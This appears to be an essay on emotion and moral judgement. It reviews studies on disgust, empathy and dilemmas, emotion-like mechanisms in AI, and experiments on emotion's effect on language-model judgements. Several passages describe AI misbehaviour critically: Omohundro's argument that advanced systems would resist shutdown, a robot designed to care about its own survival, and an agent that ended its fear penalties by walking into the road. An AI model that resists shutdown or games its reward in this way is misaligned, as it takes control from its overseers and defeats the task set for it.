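The most recent large review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), gives more support to a link between disgust and moral judgement. It found an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, but 40 of these measured how easily people feel disgust in general and did not expose them to anything disgusting. The other 61 had an average effect of 0.30.

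That is still nearly three times Landy and Goodwin's figure, but Salvo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed publications, and unpublished experiments had shown almost no effect. Their search ran to October 2021, yet their list of studies includes Eskine's experiment and omits the much larger 2020 replication. They also counted outcomes such as political attitudes and trust in other people. They found little sign of publication bias, but the usual tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. The review is therefore only weak grounds for revising the replications' conclusion.

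People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. In *Specificity Versus Generality* (2023), Donner, Azaad and colleagues analysed data from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But this does not show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strictness could instead cause the disgust, because strict people may pay more attention to other people's body odour and uncollected dog mess, and so feel disgusted more often.

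New experiments have not confirmed the effect. In *Taste priming shapes online moral judgment*, a 2025 study of about 390 people, the main comparison between bitter, sweet and tasteless drinks was not statistically significant. A difference appeared only when the researchers divided the participants into seven groups by how strong the taste was.

Other unpleasant feelings may matter as much as disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and the ice-water group gave the most severe judgements. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, people who saw disgusted faces too briefly to notice them became more willing to accept killing one person to save several, the opposite of what the researchers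 had expected.

A passing feeling of disgust has little or no effect on the average person's moral verdicts, though some people may be more susceptible. Researchers have tested incidental anger and sadness much less. The finding weakens the case of sentimentalists who relied on these experiments. It also weakens one argument for judges without emotions, since a bad smell in the courtroom may not affect a person's verdict much.

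The disgust experiments did not test integral emotion. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people each read one of 40 stories. Their anger about the act was strongly related to how wrong they thought it was, but their disgust was not. The study can't show whether the anger caused the condemnation or resulted from it. To test the effect of integral emotion, researchers have to change how people feel about someone their decision affects.

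### Empathy and the waiting list

In 1995, Daniel Batson and colleagues ran the waiting-list experiment that Paul Bloom cites against empathy. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a dying girl. The researchers told half of them to stay objective and the other half to imagine how she felt. All knew that moving her to the top of the list would delay help for children who had applied earlier, needed it more or had less time to live.

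About a third of the objective listeners moved Sheri up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. Their emotion was about the child whose treatment they were deciding, and it seemed fitting because her situation was sad, but it still led most of them to treat other children unfairly.

In another experiment from the same article, participants divided pleasant and unpleasant tasks between two people. Those who felt empathy for one of the two often favoured that person, and agreed afterwards that doing so was less fair and less moral. Empathy had given them a motive that competed with their moral judgement but had not changed the judgement itself. This fits the model of someone who knows what is fair and acts otherwise, but here the cause was too much feeling for one person rather than too little feeling in general.

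Empathy gave people a vivid and relevant idea of what Sheri was going through. They had no such idea of the other children, because they hadn't heard those children's interviews. The experiment is a good argument against letting decision-makers hear from only one of the people affected. It does not show whether they would have chosen more fairly if they had imagined every child's feelings or had not imagined any child's feelings.

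### What "utilitarian" answers measure

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues doubted that Batson's impartial participants have much in common with the people who would push the stranger off the footbridge, although both groups seem to put the greater good ahead of emotion.

Suppose a person's answer to the footbridge dilemma depends on *b*, how much they care about each life saved, and *a*, how much they dislike pushing someone to his death. Pushing kills one person and saves five, a net gain of four lives, so they approve if 4*b* is greater than *a*. Someone with a *b* of 1 and an *a* of 6 will disapprove. If they cared twice as much about saving lives, 4*b* would be 8 and they would approve. But they would also approve if they cared the same amount about saving lives but disliked pushing half as much, because *a* would then be 3. Researchers call both answers utilitarian, though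 only the first comes from greater concern for others.

In four studies published in 2015, Kahane's team found that people who gave more "utilitarian" answers to dilemmas of this kind were more tolerant of dishonest business practices and had more psychopathic traits. In one of the studies, they also gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to think people should make sacrifices for distant strangers in need, which a real utilitarian would strongly favour.

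Kahane argued in earlier work that the utilitarian answer is sometimes the intuitive one. Most people readily tell a white lie to spare a friend's feelings, while someone who believes that lying is always wrong has to make an effort to resist that impulse.

In a 2018 study, Paul Conway, Greene and two colleagues gave a partial answer. They compared dilemmas in which harming someone would do a lot of good with dilemmas in which it would do little. This let them estimate concern for good outcomes separately from reluctance to harm. People with more antisocial traits were less reluctant to harm, but not more concerned about outcomes. So some people probably approve of pushing because they care about the five, even if others approve because they don't much mind killing the one.

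Both sides can therefore accept that a willingness to push is weak evidence of impartial reasoning. Describing the footbridge results as "reason against emotion" is misleading, because a person may approve of pushing out of strong compassion, weak compassion or a calculation that involves both reason and emotion. Anyone who tests an AI system with these dilemmas will have the same problem interpreting the results.

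### Intuitions that people have learned

Haidt and Greene both describe moral intuitions as fast and automatic. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that many intuitions are more intelligent than reflexes, because the emotional system learns from experience.

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule. After each experience, the feeling about an act moves part of the way towards how the act turned out:

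new feeling = old feeling + *k* × (outcome − old feeling)

Here *k*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and a manager thinks teasing trainees is harmless, so his feeling about it is 0. He teases one and sees that she is badly hurt, an outcome of −10. His feeling falls to −3. If it happens again, it falls to −5.1. Teasing now feels wrong to him, perhaps before he could explain why, and the feeling carries information about what teasing does to people. If later trainees enjoyed it, the feeling would rise again.

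Railton applied this idea to Julie and Mark. No harm resulted in the story, but the siblings could not have known that beforehand. He compared them to people who survive Russian roulette, whom we still think foolish for playing. Someone who condemns the siblings may be responding to a real risk that readers are meant to ignore.

Railton also doubted that people reject pushing in the footbridge case simply because they recoil from physical force. He asked his students about a case in which the only way to limit the harm from a suicide bombing was to push another passenger on top of the bomber, and most of them approved. These informal polls are weak evidence by themselves. He suggested that the footbridge intuition may reflect what people have learned about the kind of person who could push an innocent stranger to his death, and how far they would trust such a person.

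Learning can also go wrong. A child who grows up where adults punish friendship between castes will come to feel uneasy about such friendships, by the same process that taught the manager to stop teasing. People also get little feedback on some decisions. For example, a judge who sends a man to prison may never find out what happened to the prisoner's children.

Greene makes a similar point with his camera analogy. He thinks people can often trust their automatic settings in familiar situations, but should switch to manual mode for problems that they, their culture and their ancestors have had little chance to learn about. He and Railton still disagree about how often intuition deserves trust. But on either view, a housing officer who has seen what happened to hundreds of evicted tenants has better reason to trust her unease about evicting Ruth than anyone has to trust a first reaction to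 the footbridge dilemma.

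## Machines built with emotion-like mechanisms

Early AI programs pursued one goal at a time and had nothing like fear or distraction. In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that this made them unlike people, whose thinking is tied to their feelings and serves many motives at once. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, took the criticism seriously. His paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) explained how emotion could fit into a theory of the mind as an information processor. Simon was writing about people, but his argument applies to any system with several needs, limited attention and an unpredictable environment. If he is right, engineers have a practical reason to build something like emotion into machines, regardless of what is true about morality.

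### Simon's argument for interruption

Simon assumed that the mind does only a few things at a time. Everything the system does serves a top-level goal. For example, a program for walking to a certain block calls a smaller program for walking one block, which calls another for taking a step.

Having several goals doesn't by itself require emotion. Simon pointed out that a system can put its goals in a queue and look for water after it has finished eating. It can also combine several aims in one goal, as a chess program does when it looks for a move that attacks without exposing its own pieces. It can stop pursuing a goal when it has done well enough, run out of time or tried everything it knows.

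The queue fails when something can't wait. A walker who waits to reach the end of the block before avoiding an oncoming car will get run over. The walker needs an interrupt system that keeps checking for urgent conditions during the main task and can stop that task to start another, such as jumping out of the way. Simon thought interruptions in people come from sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as severe hunger, and memories that make them anxious.

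Simon identified this interruption mechanism with emotion. He thought interruptions were usually helpful, and became harmful mainly when a trigger was so persistent that it kept interrupting even the response to it. His theory also explains why practice makes people calmer. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced cyclist seldom has to. Simon admitted that the theory probably didn't cover the intense emotion people feel when they listen to music. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory, in which emotions arise when something interrupts a plan or when goals conflict.

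### Deciding what to ignore

An interrupt system still has to recognise which events matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about a robot that must fetch its battery from a room containing a time bomb. The bomb explodes while the robot is still working out the consequences of each possible action, having just proved that pulling out a wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers tell the next robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands of consequences it should ignore.

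In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions settle which of countless true facts people think about, which logic can't do. Fear of a bomb in a room, for example, draws a person's attention to the bomb and the door and away from the colour of the walls. Damasio's somatic markers would do something similar by ruling out bad options before a person examines them.

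Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field of affective computing. In *Affective Computing* (1997), she used Damasio's patients to argue that computers might need emotion-like mechanisms to make flexible decisions, as well as the ability to recognise people's feelings. She didn't think every computer needed them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further. Li and colleagues quote his remark that the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion". In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky described emotions as different ways of thinking, each of which switches some mental resources on and others off. Anger, for example, might switch off caution and long-term planning. On this view, an engineer couldn't leave emotion out as if it were a separate part.

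These arguments make it plausible that an intelligent machine needs some way to set priorities and limit what it considers, but they don't establish that this mechanism has to resemble emotion. Several researchers have built mechanisms modelled on particular emotions or needs, which lets us see what each contributes.

### A robot with a guilt variable

Ronald Arkin, who argued that military robots could do without fear and anger, thought that they might benefit from guilt. He and Patrick Ulam introduced the idea in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

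1. Before firing, the robot estimates how much harm it will do to civilians and their property.
2. After firing, it estimates the actual harm, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground.
3. If the harm is worse than it predicted by more than a set margin, it adds to a number called guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the number.
4. When the number passes a threshold, the software switches off the most destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. Higher thresholds switch off the others.

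When its guilt reaches the maximum, the robot can no longer attack anything, though it can still do work such as reconnaissance. Its guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the system.

The researchers tested the mechanism in a simulation of an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a gun. The software predicted that bombing an enemy unit would not harm civilians, but the bombs killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. Each civilian death had a weight of 1, underestimating civilian deaths a weight of 50, and underestimating damage to buildings a weight of 25, so the total was 2 × 1 + 50 + 25 = 77. The software multiplied this by 0.75, because the mission was of medium importance, and got a guilt value of 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. That was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacked its next target with missiles and killed more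 civilians, which raised the guilt value to the maximum and disabled all its weapons.

Guilt therefore prevented a third attack but not a second bad prediction. The robot had learned nothing about why its first prediction was wrong. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could turn such mistakes into new rules, but had not built it. They chose the weights arbitrarily and presented the simulation only as a proof of concept.

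The adjustment for importance is hard to justify. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier would be 0.5, and the same deaths and damage would produce a guilt value of only 38.5. A robot that misjudges what its bombs will do is equally unreliable however important the mission is, even though a commander may accept more harm for an important target.

### Learned fear

Fear could help a machine avoid doing damage. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One common kind, the deep Q-network, uses a neural network to estimate the total reward that will follow from each action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, noticed that such programs keep repeating disastrous mistakes. Once a program has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops encountering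 examples of it, so further training gradually erases what it learned and it makes the mistake again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

Their solution was to train a second network, the fear model, to recognise danger. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program saves the last few situations that led to it as examples of danger, and saves earlier ones as examples of safety. It never discards the dangerous examples. The fear model learns to estimate the probability, *F*, that a situation will soon lead to catastrophe. The main network then learns to predict this value for each action:

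value = *r* + max *Q* − *λF*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, max *Q* is the best total reward the network expects afterwards, and *λ* sets how heavily danger counts.

One of the tests was a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, in which a player on a hill earns more by standing higher up but dies by going over the edge. Lipton and colleagues set *λ* to 40. Suppose the player is near the top, and the networks make these (invented) estimates:

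| Next step | *r* | max *Q* | *F* | Value without fear | Value with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 31 | 11 |
| Downhill | 1 | 28 | 0.05 | 29 | 27 |

Without fear, the program goes uphill towards the edge. With fear, it turns back.

Ordinary programs kept dying in this game, while all those with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Fear also greatly improved performance at balancing a pole on a moving cart, if it began early enough. When the fear model learned to recognise only the last five moves before a fall, fear sometimes began too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the period to 20 moves. Showing an ordinary program more examples of past catastrophes did not help.

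The results on three Atari video games were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, the program with fear scored more points and lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, it learned to get a chicken across a busy road, while the ordinary program scored nothing. In *Seaquest*, an underwater shooting game, it scored more points but lost lives about as often as the ordinary program. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy in which losing lives was worth the extra points. This is possible because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for danger.

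Fear can also reduce reward if the best strategy sometimes requires entering danger. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most *λ* times the proportion of time the best strategy spends in danger. If *λ* is 0.5 and the proportion is 2 per cent, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. A robot firefighter, which has to spend much of its time near fires, could lose far more.

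Lipton's programs must experience catastrophes before they can fear them, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a road. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear from examples instead. In their simulation, an agent had to reach a goal on a pavement, and stepping into the road ended the attempt without any penalty. The researchers first showed a memory network 38 short image sequences that led towards the road and 38 that did not. The network then penalised the agent whenever its recent movements resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

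The agent without fear survived an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps. With a low threshold for fear it survived 129 steps, and with a medium one 135. With a high threshold, so that only very close matches triggered fear, the average was 108. No version was good at reaching the goal. The average task reward never exceeded about 0.001, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from a known solution. Sanchez and colleagues compare the low-threshold agent, which avoided too much, to a person with an anxiety disorder.

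An older version of their method, which estimated danger from single images, did much worse. It penalised the agent slightly almost all the time, so the agent could improve its total score by walking into the road, which ended the penalties. The agent survived only 61 steps. Li and colleagues mention a general worry that a machine with negative emotions might put relieving them ahead of its task, and this agent is an extreme example.

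### Reward as the satisfaction of needs

In the experiments on fear, someone had to decide what counted as a reward and what counted as a catastrophe. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead bases reward on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within healthy limits. It proposes that something is rewarding to an animal to the extent that it brings these quantities closer to their ideal levels.

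They call the distance from the ideal levels the drive, *D*. In a simple version with two needs, energy and warmth, it is an ordinary straight-line distance:

*D* = √(energy deviation² + warmth deviation²)

reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose a mouse's energy is 6 units too low and its temperature is 8 units too low. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A meal that restores the 6 units reduces the drive to 8, so the reward is 2. If the mouse were warm, the same meal would reduce its drive from 6 to 0, for a reward of 6. A cold mouse therefore gets less reward from eating, just as hunger reduces animals' interest in sex. If the cold mouse eats a second meal of the same size, its energy will be 6 units too high and its drive will return to 10, so the reward is −2.

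Keramati and Gutkin's full formula can make large deviations count more than proportionately. With this weighting, the simulated agent preferred a steady supply of food to an irregular one with the same average. Keramati and Gutkin also reproduced, in simulation, an experiment in which researchers gave animals daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Both the animals and the simulated agents learned to warm up at the signal, before their temperature had fallen.

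Another simulation tested whether an agent could avoid deadly extremes without first experiencing them. The agent started 30 units from its ideal level, didn't know which direction was better, and moved one unit at a time. In a million moves, it never got more than 40 units from the ideal. Early on it often turned back by chance, and it learned from each step outward that going further was unpleasant. A robot could use the same method to learn about overheating, for example, but the method works only if the robot's condition worsens gradually, so it would not help with a cliff.

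The theory works only if the agent values rewards more when they come sooner. Otherwise, an agent that moved from a distance of 10 out to 50 and then back to 0 would lose 40 and gain 50. Its total would be 10, the same as if it had gone straight to 0, and would not reflect how close it had come to dying. The agent also needs accurate senses. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its sweet taste makes them overestimate how much it will nourish them. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make a similar mistake.

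### Machines with something at stake

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have the goal of preserving itself. They propose robots made of soft materials with built-in sensors that could detect damage, such as a cut in the skin. Neural networks would learn how events outside the robot affect its internal condition. Man and Damasio think such a machine would have an equivalent of feeling and would cope better with a range of environments. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot concerned with its survival "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters", without a programmer having to plan for each one.

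Man and Damasio tested a small part of the idea with Hartmut Neven, a researcher at Google. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a neural network that classified handwritten digits and whose own functioning depended on the digits it classified. Some digits raised its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example, and others lowered it. The researchers then changed which labels were correct, so that an image once labeled 3 might now be labeled 7. The network adapted better than networks without this design, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

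The result is interesting because patients with ventromedial damage have trouble adapting to changes of this kind. But the network had no body and could not die. The experiment supports linking a system's ability to learn to the consequences of its decisions, which engineers could do without making the system care about its survival.

Caring about survival could also make a machine dangerous. In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals were, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve anything. Such a system would resist being switched off only if resisting served its other goals, whereas Man and Damasio's machine would have a reason to resist even if it had nothing left to do. A military robot that cared about its own survival would also lose the advantage Arkin saw in robots that don't need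 to protect themselves.

Man and Damasio answer that the machine would be safe if it also had empathy, with an "obligatory link" between its own feelings and those of others. That would help, but it isn't enough. Empathy can lead to unfairness, as it did in Batson's waiting-list experiment. A robot that suffered when people near it suffered could relieve its discomfort by moving away or sedating them. And even if it responded correctly to other people's feelings, it might give more weight to its own.

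Intrinsic fear offers a safer option, because designers choose what counts as a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that is rewarded for closer shaves, which encourages it to press harder until it cuts someone. Its designers could make it fear cutting people but not fear being switched off. The robot might still protect itself in the way Omohundro described, but its designers would not have given it another motive to do so.

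### Game-playing systems without designed emotion

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Li and colleagues mention AlphaGo as an example of a system with no emotional mechanisms. It is a particularly good test of de Sousa's claim because Go positions often allow more than 200 moves, and no computer can examine every way a game might continue. AlphaGo learned what to ignore without being given emotions such as fear or hope. It used one neural network to pick out promising moves, mostly focused its search on them, and used another network to estimate who was winning.

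De Sousa could reply that Go is an easy case, because the rules determine everything that could be relevant and the goal never changes. For example, a Go program never has to decide whether to stop playing because of a fire alarm.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, faced a problem closer to Simon's. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight in real time and can see only part of the map. The program had to attack, defend, collect money and retreat, often at short notice. It had no designed interrupt system, but it chose a new action several times a second using the latest information, so it never committed to a long series of steps that only an interruption could stop. Simon's argument is stronger for an AI agent that works through a long list of steps and checks for changes only occasionally.

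Whether these programs are counterexamples to the claim that intelligence needs emotion also depends on how emotion is defined. According to Li and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun identifies machine emotions with cost signals and predictions of outcomes, and thinks autonomous agents will inevitably have them. AlphaGo predicts who will win, so by this definition it has something like hope and worry. But so does almost any program that learns to rate its prospects, which makes the claim nearly trivial. On a narrower definition, the claim is more interesting and AlphaGo is evidence against it. Emotion-like states might also arise in training without anyone designing them, so a system without an emotional module could still have them.

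Li and colleagues conclude that narrow tools don't need emotion, but that it is "likely indispensable" for autonomous general AI that takes part in social life. They mean a controlled system of drives and evaluations, without rage or panic, that people can switch off if it exceeds safe limits. Some of their evidence is encouraging, but "likely indispensable" is too strong. In one experiment, a memory system that grouped its contents partly by emotion was right 51 per cent of the time on one dataset and 89 per cent on another, compared with 46 and 80 per cent for a similar system without emotion. The task was to recognise people's emotions, though, so it isn't surprising that emotional information helped. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard way to compare emotional mechanisms across tasks, and they found no working example of the safety control they recommend.

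### Whether to call them emotions

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then thought the programs understood things. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" until a better one was justified. Arkin's guilt variable would work just as well if it were called "excess damage", and its resemblance to a circuit breaker would then be obvious. Likewise, intrinsic fear is a penalty, and the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning is a distance from a goal.

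Arkin and colleagues accept part of this, writing that "guilt" refers only to a variable and that the robot does not experience guilt as a person might. But it could still be right to name a mechanism after an emotion if it played the same role in the machine as the emotion does in a person. Human guilt draws attention to what one did wrong and makes people want to apologise, repair the damage and avoid doing it again, whereas Arkin's variable only takes away the robot's weapons.

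Intrinsic fear is closer to real fear, because the program learns which situations come before a disaster and starts to avoid them. But it does not interrupt anything in Simon's sense. The fear model affects the values that the main network learns during training, and the program then chooses its actions using those values alone. A trained program could therefore lose its fear model and still avoid dangerous situations, which is more like learned caution than being afraid.

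Comparisons with emotion can still suggest useful designs. Lipton's fear model and Keramati and Gutkin's drive came from thinking about how animals stay alive, and both produced results that simpler methods did not. But once the design exists, the emotional name adds little to the explanation. Sanchez's low-threshold agent behaved rather like an anxious person, but this could be predicted without the concept of anxiety, because an oversensitive alarm goes off too often.

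The name "guilt" can also mislead people who rely on the machine. A commander who hears that a robot has a sense of guilt might expect it to hesitate before killing a civilian, but Arkin's variable changes only after the robot has fired.

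## Experiments on how emotion changes the choices of language models

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned from human writing, and the emotional patterns in that writing could affect their decisions even though nobody gave them a guilt variable or a fear model. Several research groups have tested whether this happens.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 short descriptions of contested behaviour from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have acted badly. For each one, GPT-5.1 chose a plausible positive emotion and a plausible negative one from a list of 12, and added each to a separate version without explaining its cause. For example, a sentence about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter began "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred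 puppy" in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. In one group, a narrator expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two of her reasons are good, such as their anniversary, and two are bad, such as her having cheated on him. Suppose a model rates the reasonable claims 5.5 on average and the unreasonable ones 3. If the averages change to 4 and 4.5 when the narrator is angry in all four, the emotion has reversed the model's judgement.

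The table shows the average change in the Reddit ratings and the percentage of groups of claims in which the judgement reversed. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
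| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The more capable models' ratings changed less on average, but an average near zero can also result from increases and decreases that cancel out. The changes in Gemini-3-Flash's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so many of its ratings moved by a point or more.

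Some of that movement may have nothing to do with emotion. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements are highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Saim and Jiang compared each emotional sentence with the original, not with a version that added a neutral phrase such as "On Tuesday". The few reversals in GPT-5.1 might therefore be ordinary instability. The large changes in the smallest models are harder to explain that way, because they were mostly upward with positive emotions and downward with negative ones.

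However, the instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They told the models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which suggests that it should change.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same systematic shifts, but only four people took part, each rating 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original sentences, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85, so a different four people could easily have given a different result. The group's averages also moved about as far as GPT-5.1's, though negative emotions raised the group's average and lowered GPT-5.1's.

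### Whether a narrator's remorse is relevant

Remorse was an exception to the general pattern. Although unpleasant, it made most of the models and all four people more lenient.

Saim and Jiang meant the emotions to be incidental, with no direct connection to the act. But people feel remorse about something they have done, so anyone who reads "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" will assume the remorse is about the puppy. Some other sentences began with "Out of", which makes the emotion a motive. A father who cuts off his teenage daughter's internet access out of compassion may be protecting her from someone, while a father who does it out of anger may just have lost his temper. Anyone who judged the two cases alike would be ignoring relevant information.

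Remorse is a good reason to think better of the narrator, because it shows that they recognise a reason against the act and may be less likely to repeat it. Courts often give lighter sentences for remorse. It does not make the act any better, since the dog in the shelter still has no home. Someone who feels remorse and goes ahead anyway is arguably behaving worse than someone who sees nothing wrong. A single rating of "acceptability" combines judgments of the act and the person. If researchers asked for the two separately, and remorse raised only a model's opinion of the narrator, the model would be making a fair inference.

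The claims about what people deserve are a cleaner test. GPT-OSS-20B rated the unreasonable claims 1.70 points higher on average when the narrator felt remorse. That does look like a mistake, because a woman's regret about cheating on her boyfriend may be a reason to forgive her, but it is not a reason to think she deserves dinner.

### Paying to punish unfairness

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether models would give something up to punish a stranger. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or in their own favor, with splits from 16–14 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points sees the division and reports how pleasant and how intense their emotion is. The observer can then leave the division alone or take away everything the first player kept by giving up between 0 and 9 points.

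The researchers compared 1,159 people with 4,068 "agents", which they created by having each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) play 1,017 characters with the ages, genders and psychological test scores of real participants. Although the experiment produced many decisions, it tested only four models, so it provides little evidence about language models in general.

People punished more often as the division became more unfair and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and stayed high for more unfair divisions. Cost affected the models' choices less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more.

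Except for GPT-3.5, the models' reported emotions predicted their choices better than people's did. The correlation between how pleasant the emotion was and whether the observer punished an unfair division was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, against −0.19 for people. (A correlation of −1 would mean that they always moved in exactly opposite directions.)

"Outraged" may be the wrong word for this behaviour. Anger usually grows with the offence, whereas a model following the rule "punish any unequal split" would behave much as these models did. An unequal split could lead such a model both to report a bad feeling and to punish, without the feeling causing the punishment. Ignoring the cost of punishment is also not obviously a mistake for a model, since each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan to the human players and nothing to the models. Ignoring the cost would matter more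 in an AI agent spending its user's money on a dispute.

### Whether asking about emotion reveals a state or creates one

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested what happened when nobody asked the observer about emotion. Being asked about emotion roughly doubled people's odds of punishing. It had about the same effect on o3-mini, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's odds more than fivefold. If the chance of punishment were 50 per cent without the question, asking it would raise the chance to about 66 per cent for people and 85 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

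Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state, which the question makes more influential. But a language model's answer also becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next. Once DeepSeek-R1 has written that its emotion is −60 on a scale from −100 to 100, it may continue as an upset person would, and people who say they are upset by unfairness often want to punish it. An association inherited from the training text would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't rule one out, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does.

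In a control experiment with people, some participants solved simple sums and marked the answers on the same grid that others used to report their emotions. Those who reported emotions punished slightly more than those who solved sums, so using the grid did not cause the difference. The researchers did not run this control with the models.

A better test for a model would replace its emotion report with a false one. If the model had written −60 and the researchers changed this to +40 before it chose, a fall in punishment would show that the written number affects the choice. The researchers could also ask the model how the player who received less probably feels. If that question increased punishment just as much, there would be little reason to think the effect depends on the model's own state.

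Whatever the explanation, a developer who asks an AI system how it feels about a case before it decides may get a harsher decision.

### Anger in the gambling task

The emotions in the punishment game were about the unfair division. Ho and colleagues instead gave models an emotion from an unrelated source, then had them play the Iowa gambling task, in which players must learn which two of four decks lose money in the long run.

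Each model wrote a short scene that would cause a particular emotion, such as anger, without naming the emotion. The researchers put the scene into the conversation as the model's own statement. They also had the models rate the emotion, and most models gave clearly different ratings for anger and sadness. This shows that a model can distinguish an angry scene from a sad one, but not that writing the scene made the model angry.

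The main experiments used GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with three ways of keeping track of the game. One gave the model a record of past results, another added short written reasoning, and the third had it write itself notes on strategy. On average, the induced emotions had no significant effect on how well the models chose. In an earlier experiment with people, however, those in a happy mood improved faster at first than those in a sad one.

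Anger made a difference in some conditions. When GPT-oss-20b kept notes and chose mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it was less likely to switch to good ones in the next 20 if it had begun with an angry scene. Qwen2.5-7B, given only the record of results, settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene. GPT-oss-20b settled later with the same kind of record, but neither shift in timing reliably affected the quality of later choices.

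Four models and three designs make 12 combinations. If anger had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result in 12 independent tests would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The result for Qwen2.5-7B (*p* = 0.0003) remains significant after allowing for the 12 tests, but some of the weaker results may be due to chance.

The emotion may also have worn off, since the angry scene appeared only once, before the first card. By the fortieth round the model had seen 40 results, all more useful than the scene for choosing a deck.

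### How reasoning can make a model more susceptible

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning before answering made models more rational but also more susceptible to emotion.

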